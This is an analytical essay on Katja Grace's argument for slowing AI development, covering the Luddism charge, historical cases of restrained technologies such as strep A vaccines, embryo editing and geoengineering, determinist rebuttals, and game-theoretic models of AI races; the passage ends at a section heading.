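# Katja Grace's argument that declining to build AI is not Luddism

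## What Grace argued and what she meant by Luddism

Katja Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published on 22 December 2022, is about whether people who fear that artificial intelligence could kill everyone should try to delay it. Grace co-founded AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop and surveys machine-learning researchers about it. The essay is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

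Grace was writing for the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, writers and funders who take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Most of them worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. By her account, they had long dismissed actively slowing AI down, though advice not to speed it up was popular. She found it odd that people who would spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine thought it delusional to hope that enough researchers and governments might agree to wait. She acknowledged that she had seen only part of a large community.

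Grace uses "slowing down AI" to mean several things. It can mean a general drop in speed, such as a fall in funding would cause, or moving people and money from riskier work to other work, for instance away from very large models. It can also mean halting some category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe, which might mean forever if a system is intrinsically unsafe. Grace "could go either way" on whether anyone should try any of this in the near term. She tentatively guesses that they should, but mainly asks people to think about it. Her Twitter summary, which peterhartree (2022) copied to a discussion forum in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, says that people should think more about slowing AI if they believe it is going to destroy the world soon.

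Most of the essay goes through reasons people had given Grace for dismissing the idea. Some are arguments, such as the claim that rivals will build AI anyway, and others are closer to moods. She noticed that people who are grateful for what technology has done find it painful to be even superficially on the side of Luddism. She answers them in one short paragraph under the heading "Technological choice is not luddism".

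### The argument in steps

The paragraph runs to six sentences and is partly a joke. Set out as premises, it comes to this:

1. Technologies differ in value.
2. Being for technology, in a sense worth defending, means favouring the good ones and avoiding the bad ones.
3. If AGI is highly likely to destroy the world, it is among the worst technologies there could be.
4. So a person who believes this about AGI and opposes it is no more a Luddite than a person who refuses radioactive toothpaste.

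In the last step of her argument, Grace uses the colloquial sense of Luddites as people who are "against progress if it comes as technology". By that definition, opposing a machine that ends the world is not Luddism, because such a machine is not progress. She adds that even if Luddism is a terrible position, it is not wise to reverse it by endorsing every technology, whether or not it brings progress.

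Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. An enthusiast for technology can resist the second by arguing that people are bad at telling good inventions from bad ones in advance, so it is safer to favour all new technology than to be selective. But this supports only a presumption in favour of new technology, which strong enough evidence of danger overrides. The disagreement is then about how large the danger is, not about how anyone feels about technology.

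In an earlier section, headed "Restraint is not radical", Grace lists valuable technologies that people have delayed or gone without for reasons of safety or ethics. That section is about what societies do, while the Luddism paragraph is about an attitude. Either point could be true without the other, and combining them into the argument that refusing AGI is ordinary and therefore not Luddite is a reconstruction. If no society had ever turned down a profitable technology, refusing AGI would be unprecedented, but it still wouldn't be Luddite if AGI would destroy the world. If societies often refused technologies out of prejudice against novelty, restraint would be both ordinary and Luddite. Grace leaves room for something like this second case when she calls some of the caution "probably-excessive".

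The defence is older than Grace's essay. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that self-replicating technologies might wipe out humanity. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, thought Joy too gloomy but clearly no Luddite, and compared him to Einstein and Oppenheimer, who had raised alarms about nuclear technology. Oppenheimer is a better example than Einstein, whose 1939 letter to Roosevelt also urged the government to speed up American uranium research. This version of the defence depends on who is speaking, because it is hard to accuse the head of the Los Alamos laboratory of fearing machines, while Grace's depends on what the person opposes and is therefore open to people with no scientific standing.

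### Two kinds of Luddite

People use "Luddite" very loosely in everyday speech. The examples in Smithsonian magazine's 2011 article *What the Luddites Really Fought Against* include a blogger who had not mastered infused drinks and a man whose wife called him a Luddite because his phone was off when she was locked out of the house.

*Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes the historical Luddites as skilled textile workers, mostly in the English Midlands and North, who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. Their grievances varied by region. Around Nottingham they objected to wide knitting frames, which employers used to make cheap stockings cut and sewn from larger pieces, and to the hiring of "colts", workers who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship required by law. In and around Manchester the main grievance was the steam loom, which pushed down weavers' wages. In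 Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed the nap of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, attacked the frames that mechanised their craft. Binfield does not think machinery was the primary cause of the anger, since wartime trade bans had closed export markets and food was expensive. The attacks stopped once the government lifted the bans, food prices eased and employers made some concessions, though spies and soldiers also helped end them.

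The Luddites "were totally fine with machines", Binfield told Smithsonian magazine, so long as the machines made good cloth and were run by properly trained, decently paid workers. That seems a little strong for the Yorkshire croppers, since the frame replaced much of their skill. Hobsbawm (1952) is more careful in *The machine breakers*. He sees much machine-breaking, including that of the Midlands Luddites, as "collective bargaining by riot", in which workers smashed frames, old or new, because that hurt the employer. But he also grants that some hostility to labour-saving machines was real, and cites the economist David Ricardo's opinion that it was well founded. Even hostile workers chose among technologies. In 1778–80, Lancashire wreckers spared spinning jennies of twenty-four spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories.

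Grace saw that the history of the Luddites might complicate her argument. In a footnote she guesses that they also thought the changes they faced were anti-progress, and asks whether, if so, they were wrong to want to avoid them. She does not answer. The evidence supports her guess fairly well, since the Nottingham knitters thought the new stockings shoddy and the Yorkshire frames could not match hand-cropped cloth. Her question is harder because it depends on whose progress is meant. A cropper who lost his trade to the shearing frame was right to think himself worse off, but people who later bought cheaper cloth were better off. An AGI that killed everyone would leave nobody better off, so on Grace's supposition the opponent of AGI has a stronger case than the croppers had.

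The footnote also exposes a weakness in the definition. If Luddites are people who oppose progress, the original Luddites may not qualify, because they did not think they were opposing it. People seldom oppose what they regard as progress, so if the test is what a person believes, almost nobody is a Luddite, not even cranks. If the test is the facts, opponents of AGI avoid the label only if AGI really is as dangerous as they think, which is what the two sides disagree about. A more useful definition probably lies in between, so that a person is not a Luddite if they have good reason to think the technology ruinous. Whether opponents of AGI are Luddites would then depend almost entirely on the evidence about risk.

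Grace uses "Luddism" in its insulting sense and denies that it applies to declining to build AI. Others accept the label. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) uses the historical sense, in which Luddites worried about who controlled the machines, and recommends that attitude toward AI companies.

Other people may not agree with Grace. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom she quotes, warned that an attempt to slow AGI research through regulation would fail, because politicians, voters and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. Worse, he thought, it would lead AI researchers to see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". A sound definition of Luddism does little to answer this prediction about reputation, because people who call someone a Luddite for switching off a phone will not consider whether AGI counts as progress.

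Elsewhere in the essay, Grace replies that AI researchers presumably do not want to destroy the world either. The median researcher in a survey she had run gave a 5–10% chance that AI would cause human extinction, so she argues that a push for caution serves many of them too. If they would retaliate anyway, she wants people to say "we might get punished" instead of talking about betrayal. She adds that plenty of people outside the AI safety community could press for delay without that community losing its friends. These are decent replies, but Byrnes's forecast about the label could still be right, even if the label is unfair.

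### Radioactive toothpaste

The radioactive toothpaste was a real product, sold by a Berlin firm, the Auergesellschaft, under the name Doramad. Merzbacher (2012), in *Radioactive toothpaste and reversed helicity*, dates it from the 1920s to the 1940s. Merzbacher, a physicist, brushed his teeth with Doramad throughout his childhood, and his father worked for the firm as a chemist until the family left Nazi Germany in 1935. The radioactive ingredient was thorium, which the firm extracted from sand imported mainly for its rare-earth elements. The makers promised on the tube that the radiation would strengthen teeth and gums and load the cells with new life energy. ORAU's museum page, *Doramad Radioactive Toothpaste (ca. 1940-1945)*, reports only traces of thorium, too faint for a simple hand-held meter to detect.

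Grace mentions no brand and uses radioactive toothpaste as an example of something that obviously has no place in a techno-utopia. This was less obvious in 1930, when a Berliner who refused Doramad toothpaste was turning down what its makers sold as a scientific advance in health. The refusal looks easy now because the promised benefit has been discredited.

With AGI the benefit is a large part of what people argue about. Those who want it expect cures and wealth, and Grace herself mentions the hope of "long lives of unabated thriving". A crude calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that AGI destroys the world, *L* the size of that loss and *G* the gain if things go well. Building it is worthwhile only if

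(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*,

which is to say, only if *G*/*L* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). For toothpaste *G* is about zero, so any harm at all settles the question. For AGI with *p* at 90%, the gain would have to be more than nine times the loss. With *p* at 1%, a gain of about a hundredth of the loss would do. (The sum treats the choice as build or never build. Slowing down is a choice about timing, which brings in the cost of delay.)

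The toothpaste comparison is therefore fair to someone who already thinks catastrophe is highly likely, but it assumes the point in dispute for everyone else. A drug that might either cure or kill the patient would be closer to what most people in the debate believe about AGI. The toothpaste example illustrates the third premise but gives no reason to think that AGI meets that premise's condition.

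### Three harder cases

Grace's argument, as she states it, requires the danger to be "highly likely", so it does not cover someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1%. It may not cover Grace herself, who writes that about half of the surveyed researchers were more pessimistic than she was, which would place her own estimate near the survey's median of 5–10%. This does not make either of them a Luddite, since someone who thinks AGI will probably be wonderful and wants to wait until it is safer is not against progress. But they need another argument for waiting, based on either the size of the stakes or the value of taking care. Grace later offered one of the second kind in *The first future and the best future* (2024). She wrote that even with no chance of extinction, it might be worth putting care ahead of maximal speed, because the first systems shape the ones that follow and different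 starts may lead to very different long-term futures.

Grace's argument also does not cover people who oppose AI only because it takes jobs. Losing work is bad, but far less bad than the end of the world, so the third premise does not apply. Four days after Grace's essay, Barnett (2022) drew the same line in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*. He was sympathetic to many of her arguments for delay, but he described the digital artists then protesting against AI art as part of a "neo-luddite" wave, and he did not think it was worth giving up a technologically richer world to protect workers' incomes. One reader objected that the artists wanted consent and payment for the use of their work in training, and that he had not heard them ask for a complete ban. If so, they resemble the knitters of 1811 more than the technophobes people usually mean by "Luddites".

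A stricter opponent might accept that AI would make society richer and still want to stop it to save jobs. That person comes closest to the colloquial Luddite, but even they object to losing a livelihood, whatever the cause. Hobsbawm recounts that the silk weavers of Spitalfields rioted against machines in 1675, against people wearing printed calico in 1719 and against cheap immigrant labour in 1736.

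Someone who wants narrow medical AI but no AGI fits the argument best, provided they also think AGI very likely to be disastrous. They judge each technology by what they expect it to do, as the second premise requires. Grace leans this way herself. She thought further applications of 2022 techniques, at 2022 scale, could plausibly help a lot with longevity and other medicine. She thought that working on medical systems instead of "agentic scheming gods" might even bring faster progress against ageing, though she noted that others disagreed. This position answers the charge of Luddism well because the person can name machines they want. But it depends on laboratories being able to keep improving medical AI without also producing AGI, and Grace could only guess whether they can.

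## Technologies that societies have held back

Grace thought many people dismissed slowing down AI because they saw technology as following an inevitable path, which would make holding back any part of it futile and extreme. The general form of this view is technological determinism, which holds that physical constraints and economic incentives determine which technologies people build, regardless of what they would prefer. Grace replies that the world "barely pursues any technologies", and she offers three kinds of evidence.

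Grace starts with machines that nobody builds because they are worthless, such as one for spreading caviar on roads. She thinks this is the right comparison for anyone pessimistic enough about AI. If a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, would probably destroy the world and its makers too, then nobody has an economic incentive to build it, though someone might still do so by mistake. She then lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of concern for safety or ethics. Her last group is valuable technologies that nobody opposed but that small obstacles delayed. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, and nobody seriously tried to develop it as a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. Grace takes delays like this as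 a sign that economic forces are weaker than people think.

Some forms of technological determinism are compatible with any amount of delay. In a footnote, Grace cites the "technological completion conjecture" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. The conjecture gives no dates, so an eleven-year wait for penicillin isn't evidence against it, and a wait of two centuries wouldn't be either. But for the same reason it is a weak objection to Grace, who writes that people "probably aren't going to avoid AGI forever" and mainly wants to know whether they could delay it.

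### Forgone, delayed or restricted

Grace lists valuable technologies whose research or uptake appears drastically slower than it could be. The list includes medical research, nuclear energy, fracking, genetics, weapons, human reproduction, recreational drugs, geoengineering and much of the science of human beings. Her examples are guesses, and she did not have time to review all the candidates. Their histories differ a good deal, as does the strength of the evidence they provide for her argument.

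| What happened | Examples from Grace's list | What such cases can show |
|---|---|---|
| Forgone so far | Human cloning, heritable gene editing, geoengineering | Many capable countries can leave a technology unused for decades |
| Delayed | Strep A vaccines, COVID-19 vaccines, some early recombinant DNA experiments | Caution or confusion can cost months or decades |
| Restricted but in use | Nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, nuclear weapons | Some countries can refuse what others adopt |

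Every delayed technology is a precedent for postponing AGI. An argument that AGI must never be built has to rely on the technologies that were forgone, and that list is the shortest and the most likely to shrink.

### Strep A vaccines

Grace's most specific example is that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Strep A is the bacterium behind many sore throats, and it can lead to rheumatic fever and lasting heart damage. *An Experimental Group A Streptococcus Vaccine That Reduces Pharyngitis and Tonsillitis*, a primate study, also describes a ban on vaccine research in humans that lasted two and a half decades.

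The federal rule, issued in January 1979, was narrower than that. According to FDA's *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005), it came out of a review of old bacterial mixtures that companies were selling for complaints such as colds, asthma and arthritis, without proper evidence that they were safe or effective. The reviewers made clear that they were not condemning the purified strep vaccines that researchers were then studying in controlled trials. The agency concluded that the rule had never covered vaccines under development, but that developers believed it did, and removed it, effective June 2006.

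This is the FDA's account of its own rule, and the wording made the mistake easy to make. *The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape* (Walkinshaw, Wright and colleagues, 2023) quotes the rule as keeping "Group A streptococcus organisms or their derivatives" out of vaccines. But a strep A vaccine trial that recruited while the rule was still in force supports that account. Researchers in Baltimore enrolled 28 adults between October 1999 and February 2003, Infection Control Today reported, and *Safety of Streptococcus pyogenes Vaccines* (Asturias, Excler and colleagues, 2023) lists the FDA as the trial's regulator.

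So Grace is wrong about the law but roughly right about its effect. *The Path to Group A Streptococcus Vaccines*, a World Health Organization roadmap, notes a 25-year period without a reported trial. The fear behind this gap came largely from one study in Boston in the 1960s. Its researchers gave 21 healthy siblings of rheumatic fever patients weekly injections of a crude vaccine for 18 to 33 weeks, and three of the children developed definite or probable rheumatic fever. Asturias and colleagues point out that the study had no control group and that five modern trials have found no serious safety signal.

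The strep vaccine is an odd example of restraint, because nobody decided that the world should do without one. It is closer to the case of penicillin, since a misread regulation and one flawed study were enough to stall something very valuable. That supports Grace's claim about weak economic forces better than her claim that people make real choices about technology. The regulation was not the only obstacle, either. Seventeen years after its removal, Walkinshaw and colleagues counted only eight vaccine candidates in development and blamed scientific and commercial barriers as well as regulatory ones.

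### Cloning and edited embryos

Human cloning and heritable gene editing are better evidence that societies held back by choice. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, although scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. Heritable editing means changing an embryo's genes so that the resulting person's descendants inherit the change. Grace was struck that countries had barely pursued it, even though she thought it would make them more competitive and they had no explicit agreement to hold back. The known exception is He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China then tightened its rules on gene editing, as NPR (2023) reported.

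This restraint is now under more pressure than when Grace wrote. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about her plans for a company that would try to make gene-edited babies. NPR called it the first to announce this aim publicly. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes three start-ups with the same aim. Tie's company closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and she started another, Origin Genomics. In June 2026 a group led from Columbia University reported correcting disease-related gene variants in human embryos with relatively high efficiency, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Making a baby from an edited embryo was still illegal in the United States in September 2026. That month, Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) described Origin Genomics testing its technology on cells.

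Many scientists want heritable genome editing to stay off limits, at least for now. Three cell and gene therapy organisations repeated their call for a ten-year moratorium in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). After the Columbia result, Knoepfler called for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026), and Smith and Hunt argued in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026) against any use for at least ten years. Most of these proposals include an end date or conditions for lifting the restriction, so heritable editing may turn out to be a delayed technology rather than a forgone one.

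Countries have also given up little by holding back embryo editing. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened and implant a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that, for 19 single-gene disorders, fewer than a dozen US births a year involve couples who would almost certainly pass the disorder to every embryo. Editing can also change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and a test on a few cells cannot reveal this. Max Berry, a biotech founder who wants edited babies, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that there was no real benefit in curing disease this way and that the point was enhancement, such as smarter children. Experts doubt that editing would work for traits as complex as intelligence. If it did, countries would give up much more by holding back, and their restraint would be stronger evidence that societies can forgo a valuable technology.

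That meeting took place at a base for the rationalists, a community known for worrying about AI. People in that community can evidently want one powerful technology sooner and another later, which is the attitude Grace was defending.

### What AI Impacts found

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, then looked for firmer evidence in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. Its researchers sought cases where someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held off because of harms that would not directly affect them. They gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking others and searching the literature, chose promising ones, and recorded how much value people gave up and why. This method can find instances of restraint but cannot show how common restraint is, because it leaves out the cases where people went ahead.

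Jeffrey Heninger completed case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In April 2023, his colleague Rick Korzekwa summarised the lessons in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, adding that he wrote somewhat more confidently than he felt.

The largest figures are for geoengineering, usually a proposal to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and Korzekwa puts the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion. On those figures, the benefit would be about a thousand times the cost. Yet after the first proposal in 1974, researchers treated the subject as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the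 taboo in 2006. The number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years, but climate scientists and campaigners kept blocking experiments, partly on the ground that nobody had shown the method to be safe, though that would be hard to show without experiments.

Korzekwa is not surprised that no country has deployed geoengineering, since it works within months or years and warming is not yet very costly. Most of the trillions at stake lie in the future, so people have held back research rather than deployment. That restraint has loosened somewhat. Harvard researchers gave up a long-planned balloon experiment in 2024, but the next year a British government agency, ARIA, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor trials.

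Some countries have restricted nuclear power much more than others. France, for example, went on accepting new plants much more readily than Italy. AI Impacts estimates that the countries holding nuclear power back have forgone one to ten billion dollars and between a thousand and ten thousand lives a year, while Korzekwa's summary puts the financial loss as high as tens of billions. Its examples are the cancellation of a Californian plant at Bodega Bay in 1964, an Italian referendum in 1987 and Germany's decision in 2011 to shut its reactors. Korzekwa says American safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. Fewer plants then meant fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so restriction in one decade made the technology less attractive in the next. The variation between countries matters for AI because two power stations are about twice as worrying as one, whereas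 a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, Korzekwa writes, matching the success of nuclear restrictions "still will not be adequate".

Challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, which AI Impacts values at one to ten trillion dollars and 100,000 to a million lives. Researchers ran the first such trial of a COVID-19 vaccine only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Scientists had run at least 60 challenge trials of other diseases between 1970 and 2018, so the practice was rare but not forbidden.

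Korzekwa thinks social norms were a major reason for the restraint in all three cases, especially when regulators could enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would have lost its standing in medicine as well as its approval. Regulators also get blamed for approving something harmful, but get little blame for failing to approve something good. And scientists have unusual influence while a technology is young. An early example from Grace's list is the recombinant DNA researchers, who organised a moratorium in the 1970s and then drew up guidelines at the Asilomar conference. Mirror life is a newer example. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards it, warned in the journal *Science* that bacteria built from mirror-image molecules might evade immune defences, and said that nobody should create them without compelling evidence of safety.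 Such bacteria were probably at least a decade away, so the scientists were giving up a research goal rather than a business.

Korzekwa's largest doubt about these cases is who would have gained from the technology. Society might have saved trillions of dollars by having vaccines sooner, but it is unclear how much of that would have gone to Pfizer or Moderna. These companies may have passed up closer to ten billion dollars than a trillion. This makes the cases weaker guides to AI, where he expects companies to capture the value more easily.

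### Restraint that leaves no trace

Any such list may also be too short. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher whose work partly inspired Grace's list, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people notice the weapons that exist and the treaties that failed but pay little attention to proposals that nobody built. His examples include radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Later observers tend to assume that an abandoned project would never have worked, even if the government dropped it because of risk, a treaty or public pressure.

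This is a good reason to think people undercount restraint, but it doesn't show by how much. A technology that left no record might have been dangerous and tempting, or just a bad idea. Maas grants that motives are hard to separate, and cost, bureaucratic infighting or error largely explains many of his cases. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Vaccine developers later misread the strep A rule in a similar way.

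### The determinist reply

In 2022 Matthew Barnett sympathised with many of Grace's arguments for delay, but by 2025 he was a founder of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. Barnett and his co-founders point out that inventors often reach the same idea independently, as when Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and that the Aztecs and the Spanish developed many of the same things in isolation.

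They also respond to the history of restraint. They argue that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, gas and other sources supply electricity for nearly the same price. Cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation without it proves little about whether societies can hold back a technology. In their view, attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers its adopters quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, as happened with nuclear weapons.

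This rule fits Grace's list fairly well. Embryo screening can substitute for heritable editing, and any advantage from enhanced children would take at least twenty years to arrive. Penicillin already treats most strep A infections, and the people who most need a vaccine live in poor countries. Ordinary vaccine trials were a slower substitute for challenge trials. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes don't necessarily contradict the rule, since many of those states could rely on an ally's weapons for protection, and nuclear weapons exist anyway.

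Geoengineering is a difficult case for the rule because it would work faster than cutting emissions and cost little by the standards of states. It fits the rule only because its benefits would be spread across the world and would mostly come later. A hot, populous country that suffered badly from warming might see a large advantage in acting alone. If several such countries still held back for decades, that would cast serious doubt on the rule.

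The failures cited as evidence for the rule support it less than they seem to. Apart from nuclear weapons, Barnett and colleagues cite Catholic monarchies' attempts to control printing, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and American controls on encryption in the 1990s. In all three, governments were trying to contain something that people already had. Those failures suggest that AGI would be hard to contain once someone had built it, but they are weaker evidence about whether people can decline to build it.

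In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, attacks the essay. He points out that Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. He also uses the energy example against the essay. Renewable power once could not compete with coal, he argues, and it became competitive because governments and investors backed it early, so people can create the substitutes that make restraint easy. This seems right about energy. For the argument to apply to AI, there must be an alternative that delivers many of the benefits expected from AGI. Drago proposes AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, but this has not yet been shown to be competitive.

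Drago also calls the thesis unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say of any undeveloped technology that it must not have been decisive. That would be fair if they judged a technology's importance only in hindsight, but anyone can estimate beforehand how quickly it would give an advantage and whether a substitute exists. A clear counterexample would be a technology that offered a fast and enormous gain but that every potential builder turned down for decades, and nothing on Grace's list clearly qualifies.

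Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that this kind of determinism leaves out the chance that humanity will get better at coordinating and so become able to choose which technologies to pursue. That may happen, but it would help with AGI only if coordination improved faster than AI did.

### How far the record reaches AI

The determinist rule is about technologies that benefit whoever adopts them, so it does not cover an AGI that would probably kill its makers. An AGI that brought the cures and rapid growth Barnett and his co-founders expect would be the strongest temptation anyone has faced. In practice what counts is what the builders believe, and Grace admits that they might be "very committed to being wrong". (How far rivalry between states changes their incentives is a separate matter.)

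Barnett and colleagues are less strict determinists than their title suggests. They accept that delaying such a technology or regulating its use "may be possible", and think only that people cannot forgo it entirely. Much of what Grace means by slowing down AI is delay, so even if they are right about the long run, her examples of technologies that arrived late or grew slowly still support her argument.

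The record supports Grace's argument that restraint has precedents and shows that it can last for decades, but it does not make restraint likely for AI. Korzekwa notes that scientists kept geoengineering off limits while hardly anyone worked on it, whereas many people have already built careers on AI. Korzekwa also notes that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. Maas finds that states have more readily dropped projects whose benefits were distant and uncertain and which produced nothing profitable to sell along the way. AI companies can sell each model they build on the way to AGI, so stopping would cost them money immediately.

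## Whether rivals make restraint pointless

An AI company that gave up that income might not make anyone safer, because a rival could build AGI instead. Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten made this objection in 2022 in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, and Grace's essay is partly a reply. In Grace's summary, campaigns for safety would mostly slow the United States, so people elsewhere would build AGI first and the future would depend on their competence and values. Criticism of AI companies would discourage the careful ones most and leave the reckless ones ahead. A worldwide agreement could prevent this, but it looks very hard to get.

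Alexander meant his post as an overview of opinions, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268* (2023) he asked people to stop citing him as an authority against slowing AI. But many people do hold the view he described, and Grace's main reply is that they assume AI development is an arms race without checking whether it has the incentives of one.

### Grace's three games

Grace models an arms race as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. In each round, two players choose whether to build weapons. Building uses one unit, and a player who ends up with more weapons takes all ten units the other owns. Each cell below gives Player 1's result, then Player 2's.

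| Arms race | Player 2 builds | Player 2 passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 builds** | −1, −1 | 9, −10 |
| **Player 1 passes** | −10, 9 | 0, 0 |

If Player 2 builds, Player 1 loses one unit by building and ten by passing. If Player 2 passes, Player 1 gains nine by building. So both build, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

In what Grace calls the suicide race, everything is destroyed if anyone builds.

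| Suicide race | Player 2 builds | Player 2 passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 builds** | −11, −11 | −11, −10 |
| **Player 1 passes** | −10, −11 | 0, 0 |

Now passing is always better. If the rival builds, everyone dies anyway, and a player who also builds has wasted a unit. For anyone who thinks AGI means near-certain death, a rival's project is no reason to start another. Grace grants that few people are that pessimistic, so her last game sets the chance of destruction at 50%. If the world survives, the players divide the winnings as they do in the arms race game.

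| 50% chance of doom | Player 2 builds | Player 2 passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 builds** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **Player 1 passes** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, so neither gains by changing course alone, whether both are building or neither is.

### How much danger it takes

Grace does not calculate the results for other levels of danger, but they follow from her payoffs. Let *p* be the chance of doom if anyone builds. Against a rival who builds, building yields −1 − 10*p* and passing yields −10, so building is better when *p* is below 0.9. Against a rival who passes, building yields 9 − 20*p* and passing yields 0, so building is better only when *p* is below 0.45. The game is therefore an ordinary arms race when *p* is below 0.45. Between 0.45 and 0.9 each side should copy the other, and above 0.9 neither side should build.

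At her survey's median risk estimate of 5–10%, building is the better choice in Grace's own game, which seems to weaken her argument. The risk from a reckless race could be higher than the overall risk, however. The game also treats losing to a rival as exactly as bad as extinction. Suppose instead that extinction is still a loss of ten units, but the winner gains only two units at the loser's expense. Building is then always the better choice only if *p* is below about 0.08, and never the better choice if *p* is above 0.5. People who think they could tolerate a rival's victory should therefore be much less willing to race.

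How much winning the race matters depends partly on how suddenly AI improves. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander points out that nobody gained lasting dominance by being first with electricity or cars. He argues that a short lead in AI would be decisive only if AI could improve itself extremely fast, in which case its makers would have no time to correct its faults. On this view, winning matters most in the scenarios where *p* is highest. Amodei, whose essays are discussed below, thinks AI is already speeding up its own development, though this is still far slower than the self-improvement Alexander had in mind.

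Even where restraint is the better outcome, it takes a lot of trust in the rival. If the rival builds with probability *q*, the advantage of building over passing is 9 − 20*p* + 10*pq*. At *p* = 0.5 this is positive whenever *q* is above 20%, so a player facing a 50% chance of doom should hold back only if they are at least 80% confident that the rival will too. At *p* = 0.6, 50% confidence is enough. The model therefore supports Grace's doubt that racing is obviously wise, but it also shows how easily suspicion could start a race that neither side wants.

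Grace says that she made up the model's numbers and that extinction would be far worse than losing ten times the research budget. The model also assumes that both players share one estimate of *p*, but real developers disagree, and one optimist can be enough to start a race. A rival who puts *p* at 5% will build whatever the other player does, and a player who puts it at 50% then does better to build as well. There are also more than two real developers, and if ten rivals each have a 5% chance of building, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. On the other hand, the model covers a single move, while real developers can talk, watch each other and change course.

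Companies and governments are also only part of society. Grace wrote in TIME in 2023 that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, though researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a lot. She compared the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because someone else might. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes what people do from what is good for them. Cities competing to drag wooden horses through their gates wouldn't show that any of them was wise to want one.

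### When safety work helps the rival

Developers can also choose how careful to be. Grace's three games leave this out, so she built a spreadsheet model in which two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. More work on capabilities raises a player's chance of building AGI first. Each player's safety depends on its own safety work plus a fraction of the other's, since a developer can use a rival's published findings.

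In Grace's model, a player should go as slowly as possible even in an example meant to sound like a case for racing. In the example, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival works only on capabilities, and even if it builds aligned AGI, it has a 5% chance of ending up with a bad, mediocre future. A player who races has a 50% chance of winning, while one who puts everything into safety has no chance, though half of the safety work carries over to the rival.

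A simplified calculation, which counts utopia as 1 and both doom and mediocre futures as 0, shows why. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The future is worth 0.86 if the player wins and about 0.82 if the rival does, an average of 0.84. If the player works only on safety, the rival always wins, but the risk of doom falls from 14% to 7%, and the future is worth about 0.88.

This result also depends a good deal on how bad the rival would be. If the rival's chance of spoiling a good outcome rises from 5% to more than 14% and everything else stays the same, racing beats pure safety work in the simplified version. The friends Grace argued with made a similar point, that even if most of the future is lost, it matters who controls what remains. She thought that any humans with vast intelligence at hand would probably have a similar chance of a good future, but conceded that the answer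 is sensitive to many plausible numbers.

### Coordination without a treaty

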